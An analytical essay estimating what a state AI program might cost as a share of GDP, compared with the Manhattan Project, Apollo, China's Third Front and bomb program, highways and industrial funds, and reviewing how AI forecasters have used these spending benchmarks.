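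The CIA considered money less important than people. It cited a study that found a nuclear program like China's would need about 150 physicists, 325 chemists and 125 metallurgists. By mid-1965, 147 Chinese physicists, 313 chemists and 90 metallurgists were known to have trained abroad and come home. A program costing about 1 percent of GDP could therefore occupy most of the country's best scientists. Civilian industry suffered as a result. Two of the largest steel mills were crippled because China apparently could not design the precision rolling mills they needed.

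China continued its nuclear weapons program through a famine. In the summer of 1961, when output was falling by more than a quarter, defense industry officials proposed suspending the program in favor of conventional arms. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge, argued for continuing, and the leadership backed him, according to *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025). The United States never faced such a choice over the Manhattan Project. The episode is the best evidence that a Chinese government will protect a weapons program it considers vital, whatever the state of the economy, though the government in this case was a dictatorship badly frightened by American nuclear threats.

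### The Third Front

In 1964 most Chinese industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, within reach of American bombers. Mao proposed a second industrial base in the mountains of the southwest. His colleagues resisted until August, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident brought the United States further into the Vietnam War. The American buildup of 1950 was also planned before a foreign crisis built support for it.

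Meyskens estimates in *Mao's Third Front* that the program mobilized about 15 million workers. The book gives the cost as 20.5 billion yuan, almost certainly a misplaced decimal point for 205 billion, since the same passage describes the Third Front as more expensive than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. Barry Naughton, the economist who first wrote about the program in the West, also remembers reading a Chinese colleague's complaint in 1982 that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on it. A cost of 20.5 billion yuan would lower the program's share of GDP to 0.5 percent.

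Some of the 205 billion yuan would have gone to the interior anyway. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, cite an estimate that the region received about 40 percent of national industrial investment from 1964 to the mid-1970s. The region had about 20 percent of the population. If investment would otherwise have been proportional to population, only about half of the spending was additional, or a little over 2 percent of GDP a year.

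The figure is too low in other ways. It covers only construction, and Naughton's *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* notes that the program also took some of the country's best workers and machinery, so it used more resources than the spending figure shows. Many of the plants produced nothing, and others made tiny batches that workers assembled largely by hand.

Fan and Zou found a lasting local benefit. In places where Third Front plants' share of local employment was 1 percentage point higher in 1985, private manufacturing's share was 2.1 points higher in 2004. But the region was much less productive than the rest of the country, and the same money would probably have done more good elsewhere. A state can devote several percent of GDP to a strategic goal for years and get little for it. A forecast of AI capability based only on Chinese spending would not account for this possibility.

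### Dams, water and railroads

The Three Gorges Dam is the world's largest power station, and its cost averaged less than a tenth of a percent of GDP a year. The first stage of the South-North Water Transfer, which carries water from the Yangtze basin to the dry north, cost about the same share. The Yarlung Tsangpo project in Tibet, begun in July 2025, has a budget of 1.2 trillion yuan, almost six times what Three Gorges cost. If construction takes ten years, its yearly share of GDP will be about the same as that of Three Gorges.

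High-speed rail is the only recent project in the table on the scale of Apollo. China had about 35,000 kilometers of it by the end of 2019, at a cost of very roughly 130 million yuan a kilometer. That gives 4.5 trillion yuan, or 0.6 percent of GDP a year for twelve years. Investment in all railways was much higher, at about 840 billion yuan, or 2.0 percent of GDP, in 2010. The two are easy to confuse, just as people confuse spending on the American interstates with spending on all roads.

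Little of this spending appears in the central government's budget. A nationwide surcharge on electricity helped pay for Three Gorges. The state railway company and local governments built the rail lines, largely with borrowed money. Most spending on a Chinese AI program could therefore also be missing from the central budget.

### The semiconductor and venture funds

The closest parallels to an AI program are investment funds. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. The finance ministry, state banks and state companies have provided most of its money, in three rounds. In March 2025 the government announced a national guidance fund for venture capital. A guidance fund uses some public money to attract other investors to industries the state favors.

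The table assumes that each round of the Big Fund spends its money over five years and the guidance fund over twenty. It uses 2025 GDP for years after 2024 and throughout the last two rows.

| Fund | Announced size (bn yuan) | Years | Total GDP (trn yuan) | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first round | 139 | 2014–18 | 390 | 0.04% |
| Big Fund, second round | 204 | 2019–23 | 574 | 0.04% |
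| Big Fund, third round | 344 | 2024–28 | 701 | 0.05% |
| Venture guidance fund | 1,000 | 20 years | 2,804 | 0.04% |

The third round of the Big Fund is two and a half times the size of the first, but it is only slightly larger as a share of GDP because the economy has also grown.

The guidance fund's trillion yuan is spread over twenty years, which averages 50 billion yuan a year. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay calling for an American AI project, describes the fund as a $138 billion commitment aimed at frontier AI, but it also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy. The trillion also includes money that officials hope to raise from local governments and private investors.

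The announced totals for Chinese guidance funds are upper limits and a poor substitute for outlays, because the funds often raise less than they announce. By early 2020 they had set targets of about 11 trillion yuan in total but had raised less than 5 trillion, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Money that a fund has raised may also sit unspent for years. When a fund does buy shares in a chip company, the state gets an asset it can sell later, which the US government did not get from its spending on Apollo.

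### Total support for industry

Estimates of all Chinese industrial support are many times larger than the funds. *Red Ink*, a 2022 CSIS study by DiPippo, Mazzocco and colleagues, added up direct subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit, state investment funds and other tools. Its deliberately cautious estimate was at least 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019. Scott Kennedy, one of the researchers, later changed some of the assumptions and told The Wire China that the true figure could be about 4.9 percent.

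*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimates that China's support for favored sectors is worth about 4 percent of GDP a year. The estimate includes cash subsidies, tax benefits, subsidized credit and subsidized land, and is based on the accounts of listed companies and the land registry. The paper also estimates that these policies lower the economy's productivity by about 1.2 percent, because they direct labor and capital to the wrong places.

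The range from 1.7 to 4.9 percent mostly reflects what researchers count and how they value it. For example, if a state bank lends a chipmaker 100 billion yuan at 2 percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy is 2 billion yuan a year, but the company has 100 billion to spend. Industrial-policy totals include the 2 billion, while investment figures for an AI program would include the 100 billion. Adding the two, or adding the Big Fund to a total that already includes state investment funds, would count some money twice.

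These totals cover favored industries from aluminum to electric cars, so they are no guide to AI spending, but they suggest that money would not be the main obstacle. If the IMF paper's estimate is right, China could pay for an AI program at 0.4 percent of GDP by redirecting a tenth of the support it already gives to industry.

### One percent of GDP at two exchange rates

The choice of exchange rate can double the apparent size of a Chinese program in dollars. The market rate is what a bank charges, while purchasing-power parity (PPP) is the rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. Many things are cheaper in China, so a yuan is worth more dollars at PPP. The Alliance for American Manufacturing noted that the CSIS estimate of China's industrial support in 2019 was $248 billion at market rates but $407 billion at PPP.

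If China spent 1 percent of its GDP on AI in 2026, the program would cost 1.48 trillion yuan, based on forecast GDP of about 147.7 trillion yuan. At the market rate of 6.85 yuan to the dollar, that is $215 billion, about two-thirds as much as 1 percent of American GDP. At the PPP rate of about 3.31, it is $446 billion, or 40 percent more than the American sum.

The right exchange rate depends on what the program buys. The market rate suits imported chips, because Nvidia charges dollars and a Chinese buyer has to get them at that rate. PPP is better for construction, wages and electricity, which the program would pay for at local prices. Chinese-made chips fall somewhere in between, because their makers pay Chinese wages but rely on much foreign equipment.

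Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a gigawatt of data centers at $41 billion, of which about $28 billion is computing hardware and the other $13 billion is buildings and power connections. The table shows how many gigawatts 1.48 trillion yuan would buy.

| Exchange rate used | Cost per gigawatt (bn yuan) | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate for everything | 281 | 5.3 |
| Market rate for hardware, PPP for the rest | 235 | 6.3 |
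| PPP for everything | 136 | 10.9 |

The middle row is the most realistic, and it is much closer to the market rate than to PPP. PPP is a reasonable guide for dams and railroads, but for a whole AI program it would overstate what the money buys by about 70 percent.

### What chip controls do to the budget

So far the calculation assumes that China can buy as many chips as it wants. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules have changed repeatedly. In December 2025, for instance, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed them to have.

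Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, so 600,000 of them would be equivalent to about 480,000 H100s.

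The program in the example would need far more. At 72 chips a rack, 6.3 gigawatts of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses would hold about 2.6 million Nvidia GB300s. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so together they would equal roughly 6.6 million H100s. Huawei's whole planned output for 2026 would supply 7 percent of that. If other Chinese chipmakers together matched Huawei, the total would be about a seventh of what the program needs.

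Without imports, a program with a budget of 1 percent of GDP would run out of chips to buy long before it ran out of money. The bomb program had a similar shortage of physicists. The government could spend the remaining money on power plants, buildings and new chip factories, or bid up the price of the available chips. New factories might eventually be worthwhile, but they take years to build, and without the best foreign machines they would probably produce fewer good chips for the money.

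The controls also have gaps. Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries, and smugglers have brought in restricted chips. Yuan spent in these ways buy compute that appears in no count of Chinese chip production. Nor has the shortage left Chinese developers far behind. The best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

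Actual Chinese AI investment is much smaller than in the example. Bank of America analysts forecast in mid-2025 that it would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, or 0.4 to 0.5 percent of GDP. At market exchange rates, that is about a quarter of what the five largest American spenders invested in 2025. Among private companies, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and ByteDance was reportedly planning to spend about 160 billion in 2026. These amounts are low for companies of their size, probably in part because chips are hard to buy.

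The Bank of America forecast included about 400 billion yuan of government money. If the forecast was right, the Chinese state was already spending nearly 0.3 percent of GDP on AI in 2025, about 70 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak share. But this is one bank's estimate, made halfway through the year, and many agencies and local governments would have spent the money on their own projects.

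### What is known of Chinese intentions

A 2017 State Council plan called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly aims to get factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. Hamiltonian Journal also points to a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing and to the plans of several cities. None of these is a public commitment to a single national project with its own budget.

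Jiao and Sun, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, present China's bomb program as a model for catching up in strategic fields, and they list AI among the priorities of the five-year plan that began in 2021. They don't propose an AI program or give any costs. Their article shows that the bomb program appeals as a model to people in Chinese state research, as the Manhattan Project does to people in Washington.

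China hid the Third Front for more than a decade, which shows that the government can keep a large program secret but is not evidence that it is hiding an AI program now. An AI program at 1 percent of GDP would need several times as many chips as China makes, and purchases on that scale would be hard to conceal. A program at 0.1 percent, or about 150 billion yuan a year, would be much easier to hide among existing data center projects, and nobody could rule it out from public figures alone.

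## Which past effort a state AI program would resemble

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and federal energy research on funding, the threat behind each program, the clarity of its goal, and who would use the result. At its peak, energy research received a quarter of the share of GDP that each of the other two received at theirs. Differences in threat, clarity of goal and intended user help explain the gap.

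The Manhattan Project was part of a war that the public supported, so the president and Congress could fund it without telling the public what it was. Soviet successes in space frightened Americans directly. The threat behind energy research was mostly economic, and the later threat of climate change was gradual.

The first two programs also each had a single goal that anyone could check, either a bomb that exploded or astronauts who came back from the Moon. Energy research was supposed to diversify the country's energy sources, produce something companies could sell, and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. A 2009 House bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence had seven goals, ranging from affordable alternative cars to nuclear fusion. The House rejected an amendment containing the bill by 256 votes to 172.

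The government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to make a profit. Private buyers, by contrast, would decide whether new energy technology succeeded.

Three programs are too few to prove that these criteria determine funding, but the criteria are useful for sorting AI proposals. The table applies them to the Genesis Mission, the main federal program for using AI in science. President Trump created it in November 2025, and it brings together 15 agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

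| Criterion | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | Under 0.02% |
| Threat | Germany building a bomb first | Soviet lead in space | Oil prices and shortages | Rivals leading in AI |
| Goal | Build a bomb | Land on the Moon and return | Several, sometimes in conflict | Faster research in many fields |
| Main user | Government | Government | Private buyers | Scientists and companies |

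*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed just over $5 billion to 278 Genesis projects by July 2026, or about $18 million per project. The funding share in the table assumes that the agencies spend all of it in one year. By these criteria, Genesis is much closer to energy research than to the Manhattan Project, to which officials compare it, although Genesis has a more alarming rival than energy research did.

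A program to build artificial general intelligence would have a narrower goal, but people disagree about what would count as reaching it. A government could also choose a goal that is easier to check, such as a system that finds flaws in military software. The criteria can therefore classify a particular AI program, but not AI as a whole.

### The case for the Manhattan Project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for a secret, urgent project. It is based on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

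They argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, would give whoever controlled it first a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, and would therefore be a weapon, whatever its civilian uses. They believed that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so a breakthrough in California might help China's military before America's. They concluded that the United States should secure its AI research, slow China's, and only then push toward superintelligence. They thought that work on a secure data center might have to begin within months, before anyone knew whether superintelligence was close, because builders could not add enough security to existing sites.

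In the report, a special forces operator who inspected a data center described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. The operator said that simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, which is a reason to protect data centers better whether or not the state runs a project. However, the published version blacks out many passages, and outsiders cannot check its claims about espionage.

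Harris and Harris's plan differs from the Manhattan Project in several ways that affect the budget. Everyone they asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. It could keep its methods secret, but China would know that it existed. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists also doubted that the government could run it well from day to day, so under the plan officials would supervise while companies did the technical work.

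A national AI project would also cost much more than the Manhattan Project. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and Harris and Harris thought a national project would need significantly more than that each year. That would be more than 1 percent of GDP, over twice the Manhattan Project's peak. They doubted that the government could pay for it all, so investors would fund most of the work and share the profits from any models that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security, control and oversight. They thought Congress might approve the full amount after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do, but expected that to come too late.

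So the total cost of such a project could be well above 0.4 percent of GDP while the government's share was well below it. A forecaster has to say whether the Manhattan Project comparison is meant to estimate the total cost or the government's share.

The idea that AI would be a decisive weapon is also open to doubt. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, while China's AI developers are only months behind today, although a secret American model could be further ahead. A race might also provoke the response it was meant to prevent. Fortune (2025) reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan-style push could backfire. They proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. Harris and Harris accept that a national project would lead China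 to speed up, but they think China is already racing.

### The case for Apollo

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that Apollo is the better model because it was public and civilian, and produced technology with many uses. They argue that a secret military project would make people distrust AI, and that people do not adopt technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would outbuild China, which adds power plants much faster.

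Chessen and Martell consider AI a general-purpose technology, so they expect the country that uses it most widely to gain more than the one that invents it. Their program would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as agricultural extension offices once helped farmers. It would also pay for medical and educational uses, safety research, neglected technical approaches, a national data collection and new power plants, and include diplomacy with China.

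This program may well be better policy than a secret project, but Apollo is a poor guide to its spending. Apollo had one goal and the government as its customer, while this program has seven goals and would serve schools, hospitals and businesses. By the Congressional Research Service's criteria, it is closer to energy research, which suggests that Congress would give it less money than Apollo received and might lose interest sooner. It could avoid that by choosing one visible goal, but then it would no longer be the broad program proposed.

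They also write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of GDP "annually", but that was the share in each project's peak year. They put the equivalent in today's economy at $100 billion, while the average shares would come to roughly $64 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and $51 billion for Apollo.

### The case for highways

Under the highway model, the state would pay for computing infrastructure and let private companies use it. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee to help finance data centers, then retreated after criticism. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares the idea to the first transcontinental railroad. The government gave the railroad companies land and low-interest 30-year loans, and the companies then borrowed more from private lenders against the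 same assets. They kept the profits and charged farmers in towns with a single line as much as they could. Shipping goods a short distance from such a town could cost twice as much as shipping the same weight farther on a route with competition. In 1887 Congress created a commission to stop railroads from treating customers unfairly. Brookings concludes that public money for AI infrastructure should come with a duty to serve all users on fair terms.

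A state AI program modeled on the railroads would have a very different budget from one modeled on the interstates. If the state built and owned data centers, as it did the interstates, the whole cost would appear as public spending. If it guaranteed private loans instead, very little of the cost might appear. For example, if it guaranteed $100 billion of data center debt and eventually lost 5 percent of that, taxpayers would pay $5 billion, though the guarantee had helped raise the full $100 billion. A program could therefore greatly increase construction while adding little to federal spending as a share of GDP.

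Computing is also harder to share than a quiet highway, which has room for another car. A chip training one company's model cannot train another's at the same moment, so a government running a public data center would soon have to decide whose work went first. The Brookings essay groups computing capacity with data and algorithms as things that people can share without using them up, which is true of data but not of chips. The interstates also had a natural source of money in fuel taxes. The nearest equivalent would be a charge for computing time, and a government that charged the full cost would be running much the same business as the existing cloud companies.

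### The case for wartime mobilization

The argument for a wartime model is mostly about methods. CSIS proposes that Army Reserve and National Guard units help build data centers and power plants in short surges, and that the Army help protect the sites. The Army did similar work in the 1940s, when it built whole towns for the Manhattan Project in under two years. But CSIS notes that AI depends more on a large network of companies than on secluded laboratories, so a lot of the construction would be commercial.

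A government can use some wartime powers without spending a large share of GDP. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the Defense Production Act, the law behind priority ratings such as DX, more than 100 times during the pandemic. They suggest officials could also use it to direct electricity from nearby plants to a national AI project. Part of the cost would fall outside the budget, as it did in the 1940s.

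In an actual war, total spending would be far larger, but most of it would go to the armed forces. The B-29 program took about 1 percent of the cost of World War II, and 1 percent of peak wartime spending, which was 37.8 percent of GDP, is again about 0.4 percent of GDP. AI might take a larger share of a future war budget because it has more uses than one bomber, but a forecaster would have to argue for that separately. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most advanced AI chips, could also cut off the supply of chips just as the government became willing to pay for them.

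### What none of the past cases share

Private companies already own the equipment and employ the people that a state AI program would need. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, considers this the real difference between AI and the atomic bomb. Companies used private money to develop AI out of the search and advertising business. The South China Morning Post made a similar point about the Genesis Mission, calling the state, once the owner, a "mere tenant".

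A government that seized the best-known AI companies would get their models and, if the staff stayed, their researchers, but it would still need access to chips that belong to other companies. Epoch AI found that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power.

Unlike the Apollo program, AI also earns money from customers while the work goes on. That revenue could help a state program pay for itself, as in the profit-sharing plan, but it makes a takeover more expensive. If the government moves a data center from serving customers to secret research, the country loses what those customers were paying. Investors who expect more seizures may also stop building, and the state would then have to replace their investment on top of its own spending.

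### How long the equipment lasts

AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than roads. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year for four years and ends up with $400 billion of equipment. During those years it spends about 0.31 percent of GDP, whatever it is building. To keep the stock in service after that, it has to replace a fraction each year:

yearly replacement cost = purchase price of the stock ÷ life in years

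Berg and Ho write off chips over four years. The other lifetimes in the table, 40 years for roads and 20 for a data center's building and power connections, are assumptions. The last row uses Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, in which computing hardware makes up about 68 percent of the total.

| What the government owns | Purchase price ($bn) | Yearly replacement ($bn) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 400 | 10 | 0.03% |
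| AI chips only | 400 | 100 | 0.31% |
| Complete data centers | 400 | 75 | 0.23% |

All three would have the same peak-year share of GDP, but the cost of the roads falls by nine-tenths once construction ends, while the cost of the chips does not fall.

Better chips make replacement cheaper. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing speed each year, so after four years the government could match its original $400 billion of chips for about $140 billion, or $35 billion a year. But this would only maintain the original computing power. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival would need more computing power each time it replaced its chips, and might save nothing.

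Spending on the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose quickly and then fell quickly. An AI program could follow the same path if it needed only one training run. If it had to keep its systems competitive, its budget would look more like that of the US nuclear arsenal, which the country paid for over the course of half a century.

### The programs that nobody cites

People who compare AI with past efforts usually choose successes. A 2025 letter from President Trump, printed in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), names the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The science adviser's reply adds polio, the human genome and the digital revolution. Academic writers tend to do the same. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that writers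 have likened AI to more than fifty things, but that nuclear weapons seem to have become the most common comparison.

Comparisons between a state AI program and past efforts rarely mention the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which closed after six years, or the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress canceled the collider in 1993 after spending about $2 billion, when its expected total cost had passed $11 billion. Even if all $2 billion had been spent in one year, it would have been only 0.03 percent of GDP.

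Leaving out smaller programs raises the estimate. The Manhattan Project and Apollo averaged 0.4 percent of GDP at their peaks, but adding energy research and the collider lowers the average to at most 0.23 percent. Even these four programs are not a proper sample, since a complete list would include many more small ones.

An estimate of what a full-scale AI program would cost can reasonably leave out past programs that never reached full scale, but a forecast of how much the government will probably spend has to include them, because cancellation is one of the likely outcomes. A canceled AI program would leave less behind than a canceled highway, since its chips would soon be out of date.

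### What the state would be doing

So far the federal government mostly funds research and coordinates. In October 2026 President Trump announced a four-member team called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

Public ownership is also under debate. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls for nationalizing the companies, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs.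 The R Street Institute opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major new technology has prompted similar calls.

The cost of public ownership depends almost entirely on the terms. Donated shares would cost the government nothing, while buying the companies at market prices could cost trillions without adding any chips. The government could also pay rent, as it did when it ran the railroads from the end of 1917 to 1920. Past programs' spending as a share of GDP doesn't help to choose between these options.

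The table matches four things the state might do with the past case that each most resembles.

| Feature | Funds research | Buys infrastructure | Takes over companies | Fights a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely goal | Many projects, or one if officials choose it | Computing power for many users | A lead over a rival | Victory |
| Main user | Scientists and companies | Companies and agencies | Government | Armed forces |
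| Owner of the equipment | Mostly companies | Government | Government, or companies under its orders | Both |
| What the money buys | Staff and computing time | Data centers and power | Shares or compensation, then security | Mostly troops, weapons and supplies |
| How long spending lasts | Until Congress loses interest | As long as the chips need replacing | As long as the rivalry | The war, and some years after |
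| Closest past case | Energy research, or Apollo with a single goal | Interstate highways, but with short-lived equipment | Manhattan Project for secrecy, none for cost | World War II |
| Share of GDP in that case | 0.1% to 0.4% at peak | 0.4% on average | No useful figure | 37.8% at peak for all defense, far less for any one weapon |

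## How AI forecasters have used these shares

Since 2020, several forecasters have used a figure between 0.4 and 1 percent of GDP, taken from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as the scale of a very large AI effort. Some applied it to a program's yearly budget and others to the cost of a single training run. Companies' AI spending has already passed the yearly figures, but no known training run has come close to 1 percent of GDP.

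### A sprint beyond private means

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell when advanced AI had become an engineering problem that money could solve. They wrote that even if the United States had spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to build. Once researchers had a clear plan for advanced AI, a state might try to sprint to build it. They based the size of that sprint on spending in the peak years of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, 0.4 percent of GDP, which was about $80 billion a year when they wrote.

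They contrasted this with science that had no strategic urgency. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. The F-35 fighter should cost the United States about $16 billion a year over its 60-year life, which shows that governments pay more for weapons than for physics but is still only a fifth of $80 billion. The closest precedent they mention is an early attempt at general AI, which failed. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on it in the 1980s and early 1990s.

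Levin and Maas thought a sprint would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". This was reasonable in 2020, when no AI lab had raised even a few billion dollars a year and training OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. By 2026 it was wrong, because the five largest AI spenders each planned to invest about $150 billion on average that year, more than 0.4 percent of today's GDP.

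They also argued that technology companies would be investing far more if any research group could make a convincing case that general AI was within reach, and took the companies' restraint as evidence that none could. By that test, the companies' current spending indicates that they now think a sprint is worthwhile.

### Cotra's cap on one training run

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) estimated when someone would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double about every two and a half years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. At that rate, it would reach the cap in the late 2040s.

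Cotra based her cap on the same two projects. Hadshar quotes her figures in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*: the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years, and Apollo about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. Cotra inferred that a government could spend around 0.75 percent of GDP a year for about four years. Since transformative AI would be worth more than either project, she raised this to 1 percent a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. She then assumed that the whole project, including staff, data and smaller experiments, would cost five times as much as the final training run, which leaves 1 percent of one year's GDP for the run.

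Both starting figures are about twice what the budget records support. The Manhattan Project's five years add up to about 1.0 percent of one year's GDP. Apollo's four peak years cannot have exceeded about 1.5 percent, and even all of NASA's spending in those years would have been less than 3 percent. If Cotra had started from 0.4 percent a year instead of 0.75, the same steps would have led to a cap of a little over 0.5 percent. The cap depends even more on the ratio of project spending to training-run spending, which she thought could be anywhere from two to ten. That range would put the cap between 0.5 and 2.5 percent.

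Some readers thought Cotra should have used world output, because multinational companies might do the spending. She had considered this, but would then have wanted a smaller percentage, since coordination is weaker across the world than within one country. National GDP also offered more past cases for comparison. The choice changes her dates only modestly. The American economy is roughly a quarter of the world's, so using world output would add about two doublings of spending, or four to five years of growth.

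Cotra checked her spending path against what companies could afford. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought they might borrow 10 to 50 percent of that value for a promising enough project. She concluded that a company could spend about $100 billion on computation for one training run by 2040.

Later forecasters adopted her cap. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, Epoch AI asks when a run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1 percent of American GDP in 2021, and credits Cotra for the threshold. Forecasts that share this 1 percent threshold are therefore not independent estimates of it. Without a cap, the trend soon leads to absurd results. Fortune (2024) reported researcher Lennart Heim's warning that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory exceed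 the whole of US GDP around the mid-2030s. Heim expected cost growth to hit a limit first, and said a run costing 1 percent of GDP would need to produce "quite good" capabilities.

Cotra's spending forecast has held up better than her dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, judges that she was close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. She was far off on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. The cap on spending remains untested because spending on a single training run is still far below it.

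### What tournament forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050.

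| | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $300 million in 2050. By then, Cotra's projection would have reached its cap, which is more than a thousand times higher.

The gap came mostly from different starting points. Many of the superforecasters took the current cost, which one team thought had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and multiplied it by a modest amount. They noted that technology companies were cutting budgets, that training text was running short, and that better algorithms might make large runs unnecessary. Those with higher forecasts started from company budgets or past national projects, as Cotra did, and some expected a government or group of governments to launch a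 similar project.

With Cotra's own inputs, her model gave about a 46 percent chance that somebody could afford the necessary computation by 2050. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the chance fell to about 20 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar found that the growth of spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input the tournament covered.

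By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run so far already exceeded the superforecasters' low forecast for the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 still looked high then, and she had become less confident in it after technology shares fell in 2022. The superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, they gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on four tests, while experts in the field gave 24.6 percent. Forecasting a small increase over current costs is usually sound, but it works badly when spending is growing severalfold each year.

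### Aschenbrenner's investment path

Aschenbrenner made his forecast by extending recent trends and used past efforts only to argue that the result was possible. The table gives his forecast path from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

| Year | World AI investment | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power for that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | Billions | 0.1 GW |
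| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

He expected investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of American GDP. He acknowledged that this was far above the 0.4 percent of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which he called "surprisingly small", so he looked for larger precedents. Between 1841 and 1850, private investors put the equivalent of about 40 percent of one year's British GDP into railways. China has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP every year for two decades. During World War II, the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of a year's GDP, and Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100 percent.

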